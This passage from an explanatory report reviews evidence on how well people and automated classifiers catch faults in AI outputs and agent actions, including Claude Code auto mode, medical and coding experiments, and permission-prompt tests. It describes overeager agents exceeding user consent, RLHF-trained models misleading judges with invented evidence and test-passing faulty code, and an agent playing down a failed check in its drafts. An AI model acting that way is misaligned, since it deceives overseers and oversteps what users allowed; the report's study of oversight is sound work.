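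Anthropic selected these examples as successes, but its earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a miss rate. The classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Automatic checkers, like agents, can therefore identify a risk without weighing it properly.

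The same article separates two causes that a reviewer should try to tell apart. An "overeager" agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, perhaps because it assumes a shared resource is a private test copy. Labelling the resource "shared" may prevent the mistake, but it will do little to restrain an overeager agent, which needs narrower permissions.

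### How far to look

One obvious objection is that the search never ends, because each consequence has consequences of its own. If the deletion has three direct effects and every effect has three more, there are 363 effects within five steps. Considering each for five minutes would take about 30 hours, so the manager would do better to delete the accounts by hand. Even after all that time, nobody could be sure that the list was complete.

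The usual advice is to match the effort spent on review to how severe and reversible the consequences could be. If a mistake can be reversed, the harm is limited to what happens before someone notices it, plus the work of repairing it. It makes sense to check such an action briefly, go ahead, and watch the results. An action with consequences that could be both severe and permanent deserves a long search for problems, because there will be no chance to learn from the mistake. This is close to the rule for when review is worth the effort, with permanence as one of the things that make a loss large.

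Broadly, auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check by the classifier. The agent can also edit files inside its project, since version control keeps the earlier versions. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

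I find one part of the reply circular, since nobody can rank an action by severity without already knowing some of its consequences.

A company that sorted actions by type would probably have rated the form on the police website harmless, because it looked like any other web form. It helps to ask two cruder questions: does the action reach anyone outside the organisation, and can the organisation take it back? A tip to the police reaches outsiders and can't be taken back, so a reviewer can recognise the risk without foreseeing the particular harm.

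Making an action reversible often takes less work than searching for everything it might do. If the company archives the 4,000 accounts instead of deleting them, it can restore a telephone customer's account or a tax record when somebody needs it. Unlike a list of possible consequences, an archive also protects against those nobody thought of. However, restoring an account does not undo harm that occurred in the meantime, such as losing a customer who rang, heard that she had no account and bought elsewhere. The company may also have to delete some personal data eventually, so archiving may only postpone that decision.

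The search can stop once no likely answer would change the decision. *Seen Is Set in Stone* cites research in which language models paid for checks that could not affect what they did next, and people do this too. Once the manager has chosen the archive, it matters little whether the database deletes orders along with accounts, but it still matters whether the staff who answer the phone can see archived customers.

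## Experiments in which people judge faulty AI answers

The tests described so far depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. Several experiments have measured how often people do.

### A diagnostic system that gets worse

Schlicker and colleagues designed the heart-sound experiment described earlier to imitate a system that breaks down in use. The 30 physicians and 18 final-year students each classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, after reading that the AI system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, in which the AI was right 90, 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent of the time. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

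Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave their own classification and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The researchers expected this second procedure to help. It is a type of cognitive forcing, a term for procedures that make reviewers think before they accept a suggestion.

Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81 per cent to 58 per cent in the last block, where every AI answer was wrong. Only two answers were possible, so people caught 58 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random.

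Forcing participants to judge for themselves first made no difference overall. In the last block, participants who had done so got 52 per cent correct, against 65 per cent for the others. That gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is weak evidence that forcing does harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

The forced group's first answers were no less accurate in the last block than at the start, but participants gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96 per cent figure led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

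Afterwards, six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5 per cent) said so. Participants had rejected more than half of the AI's answers in the last block, but most did not realise that the system had failed. A hospital that relied on its physicians to report such a failure might not learn of it for a long time.

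Schlicker and colleagues give several reasons for caution. More than a third of the participants were still students. Everyone worked in a quiet room on one small part of a diagnosis, with no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The AI got worse quickly and always in the same order, so the order may have affected the results. The last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which mattered more. Real malfunctions may be subtler or intermittent, and physicians at work are busier, which would probably make the faults harder to catch.

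### Whether experience protects reviewers

Experience made no difference to the heart-sound results, but it has mattered in radiology. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and showed them suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms. Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?* that radiologists at every level of experience rated those 12 correctly much less often than the rest.

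In this comparison, the mammograms with right suggestions were different from those with wrong ones, so harder images could explain part of the gap. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, which avoids this problem. The table shows how often they called a scan clear when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

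| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans called clear: no AI | Same scans called clear: false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The most experienced readers of brain scans ignored the false findings, though the figures are rough because there were only 30 ratings at each level. Very experienced mammogram readers still did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Experience seems to help, but a hospital can't rely on it. It can't rely on a course about AI either, since Sánchez also cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

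### Why forcing helped in another experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known evidence for cognitive forcing. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or press a button to see it, and the researchers counted all three as cognitive forcing. Another group had no AI.

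When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw the suggestion at once followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent under forcing. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. People without AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so forcing reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad suggestion.

Over all the questions, though, accuracy hardly changed (57 per cent with forcing and 56 without). If forcing improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, it must have reduced it when the AI was right, and the reported averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 per cent on those questions. Part of the effect was therefore probably a change in response bias.

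Participants also tended to give worse ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On the complete task, which included choosing the replacement, forcing significantly improved answers to the faulty suggestions only among people who enjoy mental effort, so it may be least helpful to the reviewers who most need a push to think.

It is hard to know why forcing helped with meals and not with heart sounds, because the experiments differ in many ways. The most likely reason is that people could see the food AI's mistakes. It failed by overlooking an ingredient, and it displayed a list of the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who looked at the plate might notice that the rice was missing from the list. The heart-sound AI answered "normal" or "abnormal" and gave no reasons. A physician who disagreed could replay the recording but had nothing else to check, so the extra thinking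 that forcing prompts probably did little to settle the disagreement.

The comparison groups also differed. In the heart-sound experiment, even the participants who saw the AI's answer first had to listen to the recording before they replied, while the food participants could accept a suggestion immediately. The claim of 96 per cent accuracy may have made the physicians more reluctant to overrule the AI. With 24 people in each group, the heart-sound experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

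A team that wants reviewers to record their own judgement first should therefore give them information that can settle a disagreement. For the customer accounts, that would be the order history.

### Seeing a fault and acting on it

Dong and colleagues also had people judge before they saw the AI's answer. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw the AI system's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told them to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but didn't tell them that they had planted errors among those scores. The analysis covers 26 of these errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score.

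The catch rate of 44 per cent and the false alarm rate of 10 per cent in the earlier worked example come from this experiment. The experts caught 29 per cent of the two-point errors, 41 per cent of the three-point errors and 55 per cent of the four-point errors, which swap the best mark on the scale for the worst. Dong and colleagues had excluded errors that nobody could verify from the video alone, so faults in ordinary use may be harder to catch.

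Experts often saw that something was wrong without changing their own scores. They agreed with planted errors much less than with sound AI scores, yet they revised 21 per cent of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17 per cent after seeing a sound score. Leaving their scores unchanged kept the planted errors out. For example, an expert who had given a video a 4 was right to keep it after seeing a planted 1. But in many workplaces the AI's draft stands unless the reviewer edits it, so the same inaction would let the error through.

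Another limit of recording a judgement beforehand is that it doesn't supply knowledge the reviewer lacks. For example, a biology video contained a real error, placing the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation at first, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it, but the AI system flagged the mistake.

The study is small, and a single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. The resulting risk of bias is lower for the catch rate than for the other results, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

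### Models trained for human approval

The researchers controlled the faults in these experiments. Review is harder when a model has learned from people's approval which faults they overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with an automatic scorer in place of the people.

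The researchers trained small models to answer questions about a long passage and to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program.

| Task | Wrong outputs caught before training | Wrong outputs caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scorer trained for this task | 59% | 35% |
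| Questions, general scorer | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the outputs hardly became more correct. The judges put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass the three to five tests a judge wrote while failing others.

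Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 87 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic scorer did not receive the passage at all. The model therefore had almost no way to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

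Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general scorer with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less correct. They didn't rerun the other two set-ups or the human study. Wen told them that the scorer lacked the full passage because human judges in earlier research had also lacked it. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

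The finding about people mostly holds despite this criticism. Judges in a hurry caught far fewer of a model's errors once it had become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. It is much less clear how often ordinary training produces such a model. The replication suggests that when the scorer can tell right answers from wrong ones, a system will often win approval by being right. This is the better of the two outcomes in the earlier invented example. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on the reactions of ordinary users has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

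### Comparing the pair with its better half

The result of a single experiment may depend heavily on its task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most resembled human review.

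The result depended on who was better at the task. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Three of the tasks used the same experimental design, including one on fake hotel reviews and one on pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. On the birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. If so, a reviewer will add least where the AI is strongest. Sánchez describes a trial that fits this pattern, in which physicians scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without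 it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

The successor study, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in research on generative AI, and its experiments barely overlap with those in the earlier study. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The earlier study had left some reason to hope that the loss was limited to older systems, because its pooled experiments from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

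Results varied widely between experiments around these averages. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each step. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, but it suggests giving reviewers the parts they know best instead of asking them to approve everything.

### What people miss in each other's work

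People also miss errors when no AI is involved. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so on average they missed at least two thirds. Training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research, similarly concludes from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

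A list of specific questions may help more. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared two ways of checking 119 real manuscripts for nine reporting problems. Early-career researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial, but had a checklist tool and an online course, judged 6.4 of the nine correctly, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual reviewers. The comparison favors the tool because it directed its users to the problems being counted, although that is what a checklist is meant to do.

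The 44 per cent that Dong's experts caught looks fairly good compared with this baseline, and automation bias cannot explain every miss in an experiment with AI. The comparison is rough, because a journal reviewer has to search a whole paper and may stop after finding enough to reject it.

Journals can tolerate reviewers who catch few errors partly because authors are supposed to check their own work first. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that this first check disappears when agents produce papers faster than their users can read them. They ran such agents for a few weeks and estimate that a full review of the output would take months. A reviewer who finds a third of the errors provides much less assurance if nobody has checked the paper before.

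### Unusual fault rates and isolated tasks

The AI in these experiments was wrong on a quarter of the meals, three in ten of the mammograms and half of the heart sounds, far more often than most organisations would tolerate. Researchers need many faults to measure a catch rate in one session. But people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so catch rates in ordinary use may well be lower.

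An AI that is seldom wrong can still do more good than harm, even if reviewers catch few of its mistakes. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, more than 100,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, although readers may have missed many of the AI's mistakes in that trial too. Experiments built around wrong suggestions cannot measure whether an AI improves results overall.

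These experiments also give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31 standard deviations). With feedback, they may have done better (+0.30, with a range that includes zero). No study had deliberately varied the feedback, so its effect still needs testing. Workplaces could do this easily by telling reviewers how the cases they approved turned out.

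Most of these experiments also test a single judgement in isolation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. In the experiments with heart sounds, mammograms, meals and videos, participants judged whether an answer was correct. None of these experiments tested whether people notice when a system has done the wrong task well, or when acting on a correct answer would harm somebody.

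## Experiments in which people supervise AI agents

Supervising an AI agent involves much more than judging one heart sound. The agent hands over a whole piece of work that the supervisor did not do, or stops partway through to ask permission, and usually nothing is wrong.

### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In each task, a coding agent wrote a Python function, and the participant had to get it to pass a set of automatic checks and submit it when satisfied. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, so participants had no grounds for treating a pass as proof that the code was correct. They could read and edit the code, run it on their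 own inputs, and question the agent.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the defect.

One task was about billing. The code had to add up each member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds as if they were cancellations. A member who paid £40 and got £40 back would still show a total of £40. Running the example supplied with the task need not reveal this. A test with a cancelled charge is sensible too, but the code handles cancellations correctly, so that test passes. The test has to include a refund. (Someone who reads the code closely can also spot the fault without running anything.)

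Nine of the 12 people who faced the billing defect resolved it, the best result for any task. Only one of 12 resolved a defect in timetable code that merged two classes if one started exactly when the other ended. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both tasks. Results varied so much between faults that the 39 per cent average across the six could have been very different with six others.

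Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Silent defects that got this far | Where the others stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The person made some check beyond the automatic ones | 65 of 71 | 6 relied on the automatic checks |
| The check addressed a risk in this particular task | 40 | 23 got only general checks, such as rerunning the example |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 got tests of some other risk |
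| The person recognised the defect | 30 | In 5 cases the person misread the evidence |
| The person fixed it | 26 | 4 stayed unfixed |

Participants resolved two more defects by other routes, which makes 28.

People already made an extra check in 92 per cent of cases, so advice to check more would have changed little. Most of the loss came from checks that didn't target a particular possible error. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, ran that test, and found that the code failed. This is the same skill as choosing a customer who counts as inactive under one reading of "inactive" but not under another.

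The five misread results are harder to explain. A total of £40 looks ordinary unless the tester has already worked out that it should be zero, so it may help to write down the expected answer before running the test.

Participants with more programming skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

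People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have revealed the missed defects. People also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful attempts (62 per cent, compared with 42), which is consistent with stopping to read and think. An employer who judged reviewers by their visible activity would probably favour the less successful ones.

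Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.9 points more thorough on a five-point scale for the one they caught. Asking reviewers whether they checked more carefully than usual may therefore be more useful than asking whether they are sure.

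Participants saw their results after the first round of three tasks. They resolved 28 per cent of the silent defects in that round and 51 per cent in the second. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but more of the checks in the second led them to the defect. This fits the suggestion by Berger and colleagues that feedback is an underused way to improve people's work with AI. Practice could also explain the improvement, because no comparison group did the second round without feedback.

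A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts (50 per cent) when it came straight after a task with a visible fault, but in only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 attempts came from only six people, and three more successes would have raised the figure to 36 per cent. Participants also caught about as many silent defects before they had met a visible failure as after it. If the effect is real, planting errors would be a less useful way to keep reviewers alert, because each one might prompt only one careful review.

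The tasks were short, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the stakes felt low. But four of the six tasks contained a fault, a far higher rate than most reviewers see, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

### A clearer account of what the agent did

If people fail because they don't know what to test, a display that lists the requirements and the agent's assumptions should help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried such a display with an agent that answers questions by browsing the web.

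In the first part of the research, 12 employees of a large technology firm used the ordinary display, a long log of the agent's steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of them, the agent had estimated the price of a youth ticket because it could not find the real one, and only three of the users noticed.

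For the final experiment, the researchers built a display that marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used the ordinary display for four answers and the new one for the other four. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the ordinary display and 77 per cent with the new one.

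The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came only from false alarms, which fell from two to none with the new one. Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

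The green ticks may be to blame, because they were based on the agent's own log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. Presenting the agent's account more neatly doesn't verify it, and a reviewer who finds the steps reasonable has learned little about whether the agent carried them out properly. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The participants could also repeat the search themselves in a browser, which people might not bother to do at work.

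### One dangerous command among many prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published a much larger experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks commands in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

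Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve everything immediately also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Unless the vendor chose at random when to show the dangerous command, part of the drop may come from having more of these testers in the later group.

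Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Having a tester check the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 more than the classifier alone, instead of 6. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which is a common problem with adding a second reviewer.

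The 13.6 per cent figure may not fully apply to people working on their own projects. The testers were working in the vendor's test environment, so they lost nothing if a command wiped it, and some may reasonably have assumed it was disposable. A programmer with two years of work in the folder would probably check more carefully.

Other features of the experiment could have made the testers' job easier than real work. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the command was obviously dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a less obvious danger. A user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the same command in two project folders. The command is harmless in one and destructive in the other, but nobody can tell which from the text of the prompt. The true figure for ordinary work could therefore be higher or lower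 than 13.6 per cent, and the high approval rates in real use do not show which.

Nobody asked the testers to look for dangerous commands, whereas the classifier does only that. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of how people respond to permission prompts in ordinary use, but a poor test of what programmers can catch when asked to look for dangerous commands.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the figures in the article that announced auto mode as the new default. That article also reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. It gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this test, which matters because a checker can always catch more by blocking more. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions,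 which offers some reassurance. The same article called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been approving every action carefully.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted the main conclusion the day after the announcement, but noted that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still get through. He wanted independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode protects agents against hostile instructions hidden in what they read. The gap between the testers and the classifier is so large that an experiment easier on the testers would probably have narrowed it but not closed it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor.

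### Three decisions in a research project

People seem to have contributed more in an experiment that asked them for fewer decisions. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), AI agents carried out 280 social-science studies, from research question to draft paper. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model.

In the unsupervised version, the agents did everything, including writing the code for the statistics. In the supervised version, fixed programs prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. The person chose the question before seeing any estimates and approved the method before seeing the final estimates. Three experts then judged the results without knowing which version had produced them.

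| Result in the main experiment | Unsupervised (100 runs) | Supervised (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical failure | 72% | 16% |
| The data could answer the question | 37% | 83% |
| The method could credibly establish a cause | 31% | 65% |
| The text matched the results and sources | 29% | 78% |

The supervised version did better on all four datasets. The gap was widest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate fell from 88 to 16 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that supervision helps most with material the model has rarely seen, though their evidence comes largely from one unusual dataset.

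The 16 per cent figure depends on how failures were counted. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study, because the flaw had gone no further. This rule is partly reasonable, but it would give a failure rate of zero to a person who refused to publish anything. It also makes a real difference to the result, since the method was not credible in 35 of the supervised runs, more than twice the number counted as failures. The improvement on each criterion is better evidence that the supervised studies were sounder.

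The main experiment also leaves unclear how much the people contributed, because the supervised version also had the fixed programs. A smaller experiment with 80 runs separated the effect of the people from that of the programs.

| Share of runs with a failure | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed programs** | 20% | 35% |
| **Code written by the AI** | 45% | 70% |

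Across both rows, human approval cut failed runs from 21 to 13 out of 40, a reduction of about 40 per cent. This is close to the 39 per cent of silent defects that the programmers resolved and the 44 per cent of planted errors that Dong's experts caught. The fixed programs cut failures from 23 to 11 out of 40, so they probably account for more of the headline result than human approval does. Each cell contains only 20 runs, and the effect of human approval is about 1.8 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

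Human approval reduced failures by 25 percentage points when the AI wrote the code and by 15 when the fixed programs ran. If anything, this difference suggests that approval and the fixed programs were stopping some of the same faults, although Zhu and colleagues read the figures as a hint that the two reinforce each other.

One case shows how a fixed program and a human reviewer can work together. The agents proposed to test whether a health insurance scheme in rural China had reduced inflammation by comparing rural people with city dwellers before and after it began. This comparison makes sense only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and a test run by a fixed program showed that they were not. The AI played the problem down in its early drafts, but the test result stayed on the record, and the reviewer refused to publish. Unlike the users of the web-browsing agent,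 this reviewer had evidence beyond the AI's account.

People and agents may also notice different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by one group of the agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A reviewer who catches a small share of errors can still be valuable if nobody else would have caught them, though Anthropic's testers caught little that others would have missed.

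### When the agent's choice is defensible

A reviewer approving a research method often has to choose between two reasonable options, and may find no fault in either. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied this situation in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme helped farms and to recommend whether to expand or end it. The work involved four choices of method, each with two defensible answers. For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about decided which answer the agent would favour, and the agent argued for that answer honestly.

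Participants went with the agent's choice 86 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no influence. Afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their decisions, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but its effect on that recommendation was smaller and could have been due to chance.

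Either answer was acceptable in this trial, so following the agent was not a mistake, and an analyst short of time might sensibly take whichever option the agent had ready. But an organisation could believe it was getting independent human judgement when a coin flip had determined most of the choices. Having analysts write down their own view first may not be enough to prevent this. When they had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised by 53 percentage points the chance that they would switch, much as the physicians gave up correct answers when the heart-sound system disagreed.

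KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An effect this large is unlikely to depend on the late registration. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, but the result does not make its product look good.

### What reviewers saw, looked for and could do

The experiments with programmers, paid testers and research projects differ in almost every respect that might affect a reviewer.

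| | Programmers | Paid testers | Research projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the reviewer saw** | The requirements, all the code and the results of the checks | One command in a prompt | The question, the method, then the draft with its test results |
| **What they had to look for** | Unmet requirements, after a warning that the checks were incomplete | Nothing specific | Whether the question, method and paper were sound |
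| **Time** | Their own pace, usually 5 to 11 minutes a task | Not reported; some answered more than 50 prompts | Not measured |
| **Authority** | Edit the code, test it, ask for changes | Approve or refuse one action | Choose the question, reject the method, refuse to publish |
| **How common faults were** | A silent defect in a third of tasks | One dangerous command a session | 72% of unsupervised runs failed |

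The outcomes are not directly comparable either. A programmer had to find and repair a defect, a tester only had to refuse a command, and the research figures count flawed studies that got through. Still, the testers had the simplest task and did worst. They had the least information, were not told to be suspicious, and had very few dangerous commands to find. Any of these could be the main reason. Anthropic could test the first two explanations by repeating the experiment and showing half the testers which files each command would delete, or telling half of them to watch for dangerous commands.

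The biggest gap in this evidence is how long people spent on each approval, which Zhu and colleagues did not record. They did not record what people looked at either, so the results cannot show whether a hurried reviewer would have done as well. The experiment also did not test whether reviewers would still refuse approval under pressure to publish, which matters because the power to refuse is less useful when refusing means missing a deadline.

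## What the records of working systems show

The records of real workplaces cover far more decisions than experiments with planted faults, and those decisions were made under real deadlines. But unlike in the experiments, usually nobody knows how many of the approved outputs were faulty.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month and did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

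The company reached its target after ten months. Developers had started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each one's output after starting with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If a new user's output rose by 30 per cent while the colleagues' rose by 10, the researchers would attribute an increase of about 18 per cent to AI (1.3 / 1.1). Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at the same time, so the researchers cannot tell from the data how much of it AI caused.

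The same method does not work for review because the whole company got automated reviewers around the time of the announcement, leaving no comparison group. The review figures can therefore show what changed, but not what caused it.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. The last column of the table multiplies the change in each share by 3.1. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the shares and the volume cover the same months.

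| Pull requests with | Share before | Share at the end | Growth in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
| A written human comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but a smaller share of the total. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. Some of that increase was due to company policy, as managers began late in the period to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

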